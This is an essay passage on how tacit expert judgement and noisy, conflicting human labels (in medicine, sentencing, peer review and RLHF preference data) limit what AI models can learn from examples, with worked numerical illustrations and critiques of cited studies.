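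The Urbanside study also doesn't show that missing tacit knowledge caused the poor results. Nobody had tested the bone-age tool outside the hospital that developed it, and Urbanside's radiologists may have learned a different standard. The developers of the tumour tool had used cleaner images than a hospital normally gets. One manager complained that the radiologists in the mammography tool's study had not seen earlier images, which was "not even close to real practice". Lebovitz and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the labels, but they also say the labels came from biopsies. The missing images may therefore have made the radiologists look worse without affecting what the tool learned. The hospital's own trials also relied heavily on the kind of expert opinion that the managers had begun to doubt.

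Better labels did not lead to adoption either. The two breast-cancer tools had the labels closest to the medical facts, and their future was the least certain. The managers moved ahead with the bone-age and tumour tools partly because the existing methods were poor, and with the chest tool because it only changed the order in which radiologists read the X-rays.

Adding information to the input does not teach a model to decide what to look at. A radiologist who orders an ultrasound has judged that the mammogram is not enough, and a label on the finished case omits that judgement. To teach it, developers would need to record the steps in order, including which tests the radiologist requested and when she decided to stop.

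### Many rules fit the same examples

Even if the data contain every cue the expert used, they may not show which cues those were. Wittgenstein's pupil, who went from 1000 to 1004, had this problem with numbers. It arises just as easily with moles. Suppose a dermatologist judges moles by their borders, and draws on the skin beside the suspicious ones before surgery. A program trains on four photographs and then gets a fifth (the cases are invented):

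| Mole | Border | Pen mark | Dermatologist's label | Rule: irregular border means melanoma | Rule: pen mark means melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irregular | Yes | Melanoma | Melanoma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Irregular | Yes | Melanoma | Melanoma | Melanoma |
| 3 | Smooth | No | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| 4 | Smooth | No | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| New | Smooth | Yes | None yet | Harmless | Melanoma |

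Both rules match all four labels, and a million more photographs of these two kinds would not distinguish between them. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence fits more than one rule. Two other rules fit as well, one that requires both an irregular border and a pen mark, and one that requires at least one of them.

The number of rules that match every label in the training data doubles with each kind of case the data leave out. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ kinds of case, so ten features give 1,024. If the training data cover 1,000 of these, 24 are missing, and 2²⁴ rules, or nearly 17 million, still fit. If the labels are also inconsistent, even the expert's usual rule will not match them all.

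In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) describe a system they designed to learn a professional's methods by observation. They acknowledge that many models of the world are consistent with any finite set of observations, so they limit the system to work done through text, where they think the possibilities are narrow enough for it to learn some regularities.

The pen marks come from a real case, cited in Kambhampati's essay in Communications of the ACM. In JAMA Dermatology, Julia Winkler and colleagues (2019) reported that a commercial system for detecting melanoma correctly cleared 84% of harmless moles when they had no markings, but only 46% when surgical markings were next to them.

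Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not a reason for it. John Zech and colleagues described another example in a 2018 study of pneumonia on chest X-rays. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from another source, and a model could identify the source from the image. A model trained on both could therefore do well partly by recognising the source. Testing it on more images from the same sources would not expose this, since the shortcut works there too.

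One defence of learning from examples is that people also learn from a limited number of cases. The students in Polanyi's radiology class could have picked up many silly rules from the X-rays they saw but didn't, presumably because they already knew a good deal about bodies and pictures. A learning program also favours some of the rules that fit its examples over others, and one that has already trained on a huge range of images or text starts with something like the students' background knowledge. This helps but can't guarantee the right rule, because training often favours whatever feature is easiest to detect, and a purple line is easier to detect than an irregular border.

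A more dependable remedy is to vary the cases. In the invented example, adding one melanoma without a pen mark and one harmless mole with a mark would leave the border rule as the only one that fits. But somebody has to think of including them. Dermatologists are unlikely to mention that they ignore pen marks, just as the experts interviewed by knowledge engineers left out what seemed too obvious to say. Once someone has noticed the problem, one sentence may be enough to describe it, and Kambhampati wants machines to accept this sort of advice. Pinhanez similarly wants experts to teach machines with concepts and definitions as well as examples. Explicit knowledge is thus useful even for a task that nobody can fully describe, because it can rule out some wrong ways of doing it.

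### Knowledge that never reaches the record

A model cannot learn from examples that do not exist. Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made this point in a July 2026 keynote address. In *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), she says that tacit knowledge "casts only scant shadows into the digital record" and that AI models therefore represent it only faintly.

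One of her examples is a chemical plant that installed a central control room, where operators could monitor data from the whole site. This gave them less control than the company had expected. Experienced operators used to notice trouble coming as they walked around, from a new smell, a change of sound or a whiff of oil, and they could not do this from the control room. Her other examples are about the reasons for decisions. At a 2026 conference on software architecture, several teams used AI to work out the design of programs from their code. They mostly recovered the parts and the dependencies between them, but mostly failed to recover the ideas behind that structure. She also reports that Ford lost critical knowledge when it tried to replace people with AI, and is now trying to rehire senior engineers.

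The Brookings Institution commentary *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* makes the stronger claim that someone must extract tacit knowledge and put it into words before AI can learn or use it. The commentary draws on a review of 102 randomised trials of employment programmes. For vocational training, the measured features of the programmes and their settings explained about 30% of the variation in results, and the commentary suggests that practitioners' tacit skill may account for some of the rest. Measurement error and other unmeasured factors could also account for some of it.

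AI systems don't always need human judgement to be put into words, as driverless cars show. Cho and colleagues even used language models to infer experts' unstated ways of deciding from examples of what the experts did, and then to put these into words.

Shaw's claim is harder to dismiss because it is about what people record, in words or otherwise. Coding models now do a great deal of everyday software work, and they follow many conventions they could have learned from other people's programs without a manual. Shaw accepts that AI does well when new software closely resembles old software. But a model cannot learn from other programs why one team rejected the obvious design if the reason came up in a conversation with a client that nobody recorded. She distinguishes such tacit context from implicit context, which someone could infer from other information, such as a project's notes and messages.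 Giving a model those notes and messages would help only with implicit context.

Nobody had recorded the smells at the chemical plant, but the company could have installed microphones and gas sensors. A model might then have learned which readings came before a fault, without any operator having to describe the smell. The engineers would still have had to know which sensors to install. If Polanyi is right that people often cannot identify the clues they rely on, the operators could not have given them a complete list of what to measure. So even when nobody has to state the judgement, somebody still has to decide what to record, and may leave out the clue that matters.

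Knowledge can also be missing from training data for more ordinary reasons. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week study, carried out in 2025, of a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. The team wanted example conversations from experts in teaching. The experts grew tired of the repetitive work, struggled to design criteria for judging the chatbot, and worried about having their knowledge in the training data. The team could not get enough material from them, so it used data augmentation, which means making additional examples from existing ones. Better pay, shorter sessions and clear terms of consent might have got more of the experts' knowledge into the data. These changes would help less with what Collins calls collective knowledge, because a record of what a community accepts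 goes out of date as the community changes.

### What the data must contain

For a model to learn a tacit judgement from examples, the data must include the cues the expert used, or something that reliably goes with them. Experts cannot list these cues, but developers can check for them indirectly by giving other experts only the recorded material and seeing whether they judge as well as usual. If radiologists do much worse with two cropped ultrasound images than with the patient's full file, the images lack something radiologists rely on. A model might still succeed with those images, because it may use details that people overlook. One of the Urbanside managers thought the mammography tool made more use of image texture than radiologists can.

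The cases also have to vary enough to separate the expert's cues from whatever usually accompanies them. Many near-identical cases won't do this, and unusual cases are the hardest for developers to collect. The customer-support assistant brought the largest gains on moderately rare problems, which individual agents had seldom met but which appeared often enough in the training data.

Finally, the label has to track the expert's judgement, changing when the expert's view of the case changes and not for other reasons. Labels often don't. Pinhanez cites evidence that people who label data get bored, make frequent mistakes and let the meaning of their categories drift, and that people who train a machine interactively tend to avoid being too harsh with it. A substitute label, such as whether a journal accepted a paper, tracks expert judgement only partly. Even a label that tracks it perfectly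 will reproduce the expert's errors.

Customer support comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. The agent and the model both work from the typed conversation, and the company has many past conversations on file and often knows whether the customer's problem was solved. Judging research proposals is harder. In TASTE, the researchers and the models could read the same proposals, but the researchers often disagreed about which was better. If two experts would label a case differently, or one expert would change the label a week later, there is no single judgement for the label to record.

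## How much do judges disagree with each other and with themselves?

Researchers measure inconsistency by giving several judges the same case, or one judge the same case twice. They have done this with insurance premiums, prison sentences, scientific papers, tissue samples and moral dilemmas. The results depend heavily on which cases a study includes, because people who often disagree about close calls may agree almost perfectly on clear cases.

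### Splitting error into parts

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) uses this equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how far they typically lie from that average. Kahneman calls the equation "completely trivial" in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, but he thinks it is important because it makes noise as damaging as bias of the same size. Noise then divides into the three kinds that Hesselberg and colleagues used for grant reviews:

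noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Pattern noise here covers only the differences that persist when a judge sees the same case again.

Suppose that two judges, Adams and Brown, each sentence the same burglar and the same fraudster twice, months apart, without remembering their first decisions. Suppose also that the right sentences are 6 years for the burglary and 4 for the fraud (all figures are invented).

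| Judge | Case | Right sentence | First sentence | Second sentence | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Burglary | 6 | 11 | 9 | +5, +3 |
| Adams | Fraud | 4 | 5 | 7 | +1, +3 |
| Brown | Burglary | 6 | 5 | 3 | −1, −3 |
| Brown | Fraud | 4 | 3 | 5 | −1, +1 |

The eight errors average +1 year, which is the bias. Adams's errors average +3 and Brown's −1. Each judge is 2 years from the overall average, so level noise is 2. Adams is also a year harsher on the burglar than she is overall, and a year softer on the fraudster. Brown does the opposite, so pattern noise is 1. Every sentence is a year above or below that judge's average for the case, so occasion noise is 1. The squared errors average 7, which equals 1² + 2² + 1² + 1². Removing the bias would reduce this to 6, while making the two judges equally severe overall would instead reduce it to 3.

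We need to know the right sentences only to calculate the bias. Without them, we could still measure how far each sentence is from the average for its case and get the same three figures for noise. An organisation can therefore run a noise audit, in which its staff independently judge the same cases, without knowing the right answers.

The equation also gives equal weight to a sentence two years too long and one two years too short. Someone who thinks the overlong sentence is worse would need a different measure of error, which might not split so neatly into bias and noise.

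### Insurers and judges

Kahneman became interested in noise through an audit at a large insurance company, where 48 underwriters set premiums for the same cases in 2015, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*. In a quotation in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), he explains that the measure is the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums, divided by their average. Executives typically expected about 10%. The result was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. If the lower of two premiums were $10,000, the higher would be about $11,050 with a 10% difference and about $17,600 with a 55% difference.

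The underwriters' disagreement is hard to defend as a healthy variety of opinion, since the customer gets whichever underwriter happens to be free. But the audit used cases written for the purpose, and Kahneman has not named the company, so outsiders can't check how much information the cases left out. *Noise*, an article for managers by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes a real case in which a customer accidentally sent the same file to two offices of a financial firm. The offices gave very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor.

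*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) surveyed federal judges across the United States about criminal sentencing. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report in their book that 208 judges each set sentences for the same 16 imaginary cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years, according to their summary, *Noise*, for Next Big Idea Club. The book gives 2.4 years each for level noise and pattern noise, so total noise is about 3.4 years (the square root of 2.4² + 2.4²). The pattern noise figure includes occasion noise because each judge saw each case only once.

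These judges read short descriptions, without seeing a defendant or hearing lawyers argue. With fuller information they might have agreed more, or less, since there would have been more to disagree about. The survey also predates the federal sentencing guidelines of 1987, so it doesn't measure how much American judges differ now. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can study real cases instead of imaginary ones. With enough cases, a lasting difference between two judges' average sentences must then be level noise. This method reveals pattern noise less directly, because no two judges sentence the same defendant.

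### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees, whose decisions counted. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analyse the 2014 experiment, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report a larger experiment from 2021, in which the committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper.

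| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee did not match | 49% | 51% |
| Cohen's kappa, calculated from these counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In 2021, the committees disagreed on 23% of papers. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%, so the actual committees did better than chance but were far from consistent. If the conference had repeated the process with different reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have changed. This proportion is higher than 23% because it is a share of accepted papers rather than of all submissions, though both figures describe the same 203 papers.

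Many of the splits were close calls. The area chairs, who recommend decisions, could mark a paper as one that might move up or down. The disagreement rate fell to 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a split as agreement if such a move would have removed it. However, on 24 papers the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. The committees also agreed very little about the best papers. One picked 29 for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. These selections would be very noisy labels for training a model to recognise outstanding papers.

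The two committees did not see exactly the same material, because authors replied separately to each set of reviews, and a better reply may have helped one copy of a paper. The 2021 count also includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, which appear in the table as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27% of papers.

Cortes and Lawrence also divided the variance in the 2014 review scores into a part shared by a paper's reviewers (1.28), a part due to each reviewer's general severity (0.24), and a remainder specific to one reviewer's view of one paper (1.27). The severity part, or level noise, was only about 9% of the total, while the remainder, which mixes pattern and occasion noise, was about 46%. Adjusting scores for reviewers' severity would have removed little of the inconsistency.

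They think this explains why the two committees' average scores had a correlation of only 0.55, since their model implies 0.50. But that figure is for two individual reviewers. Each paper had at least three reviewers per committee, and averaging three independent opinions should have raised the correlation to about 0.75, or 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3). One possible reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other, so their scores agree partly for reasons other than the paper's quality.

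Journal reviewers also often disagree. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.17 across the 26 results that used it. The other 44 results used various kinds of correlation, which averaged 0.34. Both figures may be too high. Among the studies behind the second figure, the larger ones found less agreement, probably because journals publish small studies mainly when they report high agreement. The NeurIPS kappas are higher than 0.17, but they compare decisions by whole committees, while most of the journal studies compare individual reviewers.

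Some of the low agreement that *Noise* and Bornmann and colleagues treat as a problem may come from how agreement is measured. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, an analysis of a German journal, argues that the usual version of kappa makes peer review look less reliable than it is. With an alternative version, the journal's reviewers agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection. The complaint is reasonable, because kappa depends on how common each verdict is. It doesn't affect the finding that half of the accepted NeurIPS papers would have been different, because that is a simple count.

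Agreement is no higher in more recent results. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers to sort management research ideas into four levels of quality. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.03 to 0.05. But the descriptions of the ideas omitted each study's methods and results, which reviewers of a full paper would have used.

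### The same doctor, the same slide

Two people may disagree because they value different things. Differing values can't explain why one person gives different answers to the same question, unless that person's values changed in between. Test-retest studies therefore give clearer evidence of noise than studies of disagreement between people.

Pathology is a good field for measuring consistency because a glass slide doesn't change between readings. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, Sara Jackson and colleagues (2017) had 49 pathologists read slides from 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. A pathologist's two readings agreed 92% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 53% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. Different pathologists agreed with one another on atypia 43% of the time. Most of the disagreement between pathologists on atypia is what we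 would expect given how often they disagree with themselves.

Joann Elmore and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in skin biopsies. When pathologists read the same slide again, they repeated their diagnosis about 83% of the time for the most serious group of melanomas, but about 35% of the time for moderately abnormal moles. Both studies deliberately included many more borderline cases than pathologists normally see, so these rates don't describe normal practice. The pathologists also had only one slide per case and could not order further tests or ask a colleague.

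### The same moral question, a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. People answered on a scale from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. On average, 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they were not just small shifts around the midpoint. More than half of the people reversed at least one judgement.

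Some participants may have changed their verdicts because they thought again and found a good reason to. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 participants back for a third round. People who had changed their verdict on a dilemma were more likely to change it again, which is not what we would expect if most had reached a more considered view. Only 16% said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for about a fifth of the changed verdicts. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say the other changes could be measurement error. People may not take imaginary dilemmas very seriously, and they may be more consistent about real decisions.

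Kidney allocation is closer to a judgement that somebody might want an AI system to learn. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies analysed answers from 52 people, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. People gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the three harder ones. Of the 52 people, 47 changed their answer to at least one repeated pair.

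This measure overstates how consistent people are, because it compares each answer with the person's most common one. Someone who chooses patient A 86% of the time will give different answers on two random occasions with a probability of 24% (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Someone who tossed a coin every time would still score at least 50%.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of this inconsistency. On the harder pairs, people took longer when they gave an answer that differed from their usual one. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's answers how much weight they gave to facts such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. People were less consistent when the two patients were nearly equal by these weights.

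*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 404 people, who changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair of patients. The rate was higher when each patient had several points in their favour. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but didn't complete three sessions, and they may have been less consistent than those who did.

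Some people in this study relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues point out that the choices alone don't show which it was. None of the participants were transplant doctors, who might have more settled views.

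### Preference comparisons for language models

Agreement is also modest in the preference comparisons that developers use for RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that a second group, who had supplied none of the data, agreed about 77% of the time. In the same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowd workers.

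These rates are now mainly of historical interest. Models in 2022 often made obvious mistakes, which gave annotators an easy reason to prefer the other answer. Choosing between two good answers from a current model is probably harder.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students relabel 720 pairs of 2022 answers from Anthropic's data, with two students for each pair. The students could prefer either answer or neither. Each pair's two students gave the same verdict on 59% of the pairs and preferred opposite answers on 19%. On the remaining 22%, only one student had a preference. The kappa was 0.40. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so annotators with detailed guidelines might agree more.

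The same students also scored each answer separately, from 1 to 5, at a different time. The preference implied by a student's two scores matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time. So the students agreed with themselves about as often as they agreed with each other. This isn't a pure test of consistency, because a student might give two answers a 4 and still slightly prefer one when comparing them directly.

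Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that only about a quarter of the pairs that caused the most disagreement in one format did so in the other. A developer who removes the pairs on which annotators disagree may therefore be removing pairs they would have agreed on in another format.

### Is the variation a fault?

Some scholars of peer review think disagreement between reviewers can be desirable. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar, who thought too much agreement meant an editor had chosen reviewers who were too alike. They also quote Liv Langfeldt, who argues that a panel with low agreement may be highly competent because it represents many views of what good research is.

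This is a good argument for putting different kinds of expert on the same committee, but a weaker defence of the NeurIPS results, where the disagreement was between committees. If a paper needs both a theorist and an experimenter to assess it, each committee should have both, because an author gains nothing when the verdict depends on which committee gets the paper.

Cortes and Lawrence worry instead that committees can agree and still choose badly, as two committees would if both accepted the papers with the most references. If committees are going to make mistakes anyway, some variation may stop them from rejecting the same kind of paper every time. To look for such mistakes, they compared review scores with citations seven years later. They found no significant correlation (0.05) among 414 accepted papers, but they did find one among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They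 conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations are a crude measure of quality, and the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation among them harder to detect.

The easiest ways to remove noise from sentencing can make judgements worse. A rule that gave every burglar six years would be perfectly consistent, but it would ignore differences between burglars that ought to matter. In an audit, the judges all get the same facts, so variation between them is easier to criticise, but two judges may still have defensible reasons for weighing those facts differently.

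Occasion noise is harder to defend on any of these grounds. A pathologist who calls the same slide atypical in March and benign in December is drawing on the same expertise both times. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that such variation could still prevent the same mistake from happening every time, but the patient would be better off if the pathologist read the slide twice and investigated any difference.

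## Why do judges disagree, and should training data keep the disagreement?

How a developer should handle conflicting labels depends on why the annotators disagreed, which the labels alone seldom reveal. If one annotator clicked on the wrong answer, the developer should correct that label. But if both understood the case and value different things, changing either label overrules somebody who made no mistake.

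### Six causes of disagreement

The simplest cause of disagreement is a mistake. An annotator gets tired, skims an answer or misreads the scale, and would change the label if somebody pointed out the mistake.

Unclear instructions also cause disagreement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, imagine annotators separating factual statements from evaluative religious speech. They expect annotators to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual, but to disagree about a sentence that expresses pity for some miserable men and ends "Bless them!" If the instructions specified whether everyday expressions like this count as religious, much of the disagreement would probably disappear.

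Annotators may also disagree because they lack information. Two lawyers who know only that somebody complained of an unfair trial may pick out different facts, because one assumes the complaint is about delay and the other assumes it is about a biased judge.

Judges sometimes disagree because they interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. These annotators might want exactly the same things from a chatbot and still give different labels.

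Judges can disagree because their values differ, even when they have the same information and read the words the same way. If a user wants ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one annotator may prefer an answer that supplies them and another an answer that refuses. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI model from 0 to 100. People who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, partly because most of it came from differences between the requests.

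Finally, a person may have no settled opinion. One participant in a chatbot study rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

These causes can combine. For example, annotators from different backgrounds may read an ambiguous sentence differently. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts causes by source (the data, the task or the annotator) and separately by whether the variation is systematic or random. A model can learn only the systematic variation.

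### What divides annotators in preference data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in *Diverging Preferences*. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators preferred different answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

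The researchers read 100 of these split pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. Three of them then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, so they often disagreed about the causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
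| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

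The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over one pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors.

The method doesn't fully support that conclusion. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the model's answers, such as invented facts, which some annotators missed or thought unimportant. No category covers annotators' own mistakes. Two answers also nearly always differ in length or format, so a coder can usually find a plausible cause for a disagreement, whether or not it influenced anyone. The researchers did not test whether annotators would repeat their choices, so a disagreement over length could come from people with firm, opposite tastes or from people whose preferences change from day to day.

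Their findings about reward models don't depend on why annotators disagreed. They trained several models on these labels and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One, trained on the annotators' combined labels, predicted each answer's helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on the better one, and by 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34, much closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie.

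In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses was not a useful sign that annotators disagreed about them. When the gap was used to tell disputed pairs from agreed ones, the AUC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's did not help. Reward models that predict a spread of scores did better, with an AUC of up to 0.65. A language model trained against an ordinary reward model may therefore learn almost as strongly from a contested case as from a clear one.

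Language models acting as judges had the same problem in these tests, which used models from 2024 or earlier. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner for 73% of the pairs where annotators agreed and 76% of the pairs where they strongly disagreed. When annotators were divided between an answer that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

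### When there may be no preference to record

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether the labels record people's preferences at all before asking how to combine those preferences. They think the usual debate about disagreement skips this step.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question at different times gave answers that were barely related. Such answers became known as non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later, the psychologist Paul Slovic and others argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. This would explain why people respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality", and why they sometimes choose option A over option B but give B the higher score.

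To look for similar behaviour in training data, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected from 1,500 people in conversation with 21 language models. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and sorted them into four categories:

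| Category | Example of what the person scored | Scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no opinion | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact: the score reflects confusion or inattention | An answer that only repeats the question | 47, 1 | 4 |
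| Genuine but unsettled preference | An answer agreeing that the leader of an insurrection is not a good person | 63, 85 | 1 |

These counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at inconsistent scores. The categories also depend on how the researchers read the content. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges under non-attitudes because they could think of no preference anyone might have about them. Treating this pattern as evidence that people lack opinions about greetings would therefore be circular.

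The way PRISM collected its scores may also explain some of the disagreement. Kirk and colleagues had people rate answers by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" without seeing the number. At the start of a conversation, people saw answers from up to four models together, so the same greeting might deserve 50 next to a warmer one and 100 next to a rude one. A score of 10 is harder to explain this way.

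Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar requests. They considered three pairs equivalent. In 17% of the comparisons on these three, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the average ratings of these two requests also differed, at 80 and 65, so many people may have seen a real difference. The reworded version gave maximising power as its aim, which sounds more like engineering than sabotage.

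In the other four pairs, the researchers judged one request to be more harmful. In about 8% of the paired ratings, the less harmful request scored more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. This looks more like inattention or the lack of a real opinion than a considered view.

The overall rates of inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues report are less reliable. They count two scores on similar items as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points, which gives 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure includes the four pairs whose ratings ought to differ. By the stricter standards above, only 12% of the PluriHarms ratings were strongly inconsistent. For PRISM, an appendix gives a rate of 55% in a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs. If those pairs were matched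 on prompts but not answers, the rate would include cases where someone liked one model's answer more than another's.

### The inconsistency ratio and the 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues also wanted a measure that works without repeated items. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated this for each person and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's ratings

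A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across requests in general. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences.

This is a doubtful test of consistency. Li and colleagues deliberately used requests that ranged from harmless to plainly harmful, so a careful person's ratings should vary within a theme. Suppose a theme contains five such requests, and random sets of five ratings have an average variance of 800 for each of two people (the numbers are invented). The first person judges each request separately and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, so the variance is 800 and the ratio is 1, no better than random. The second person reacts to the topic and gives 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, so the variance is 10 and the ratio is about 0.01. By this measure the second person is more consistent,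 despite barely distinguishing between the requests.

The same problem affects the study's main result. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median ratio and found that the "more consistent" half rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. They conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive. But an annotator who rates almost everything in a theme near 100 has little room to vary, so strict annotators may get low ratios partly for that reason.

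They then simulated a small annotation project by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each request and taking the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. According to their abstract, removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, however, keeping the more consistent half of annotators flipped only 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%, and keeping the less consistent half flipped 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the abstract's figure seems to combine the results of two opposite filters.

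An 11% change would still matter to a developer training a safety filter. The change shows that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but it doesn't show that the filtered labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is not yet known whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way improves a reward model.

### Is consistency a fair test of a real preference?

A repeated question is a better test than the inconsistency ratio, but it can still miss annotators who are consistent for the wrong reasons. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", or who always picks the longer answer without reading either, will give the same answers next week. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such checks can't detect a consistent misreading. They suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or checking whether particular items work differently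 for different groups.

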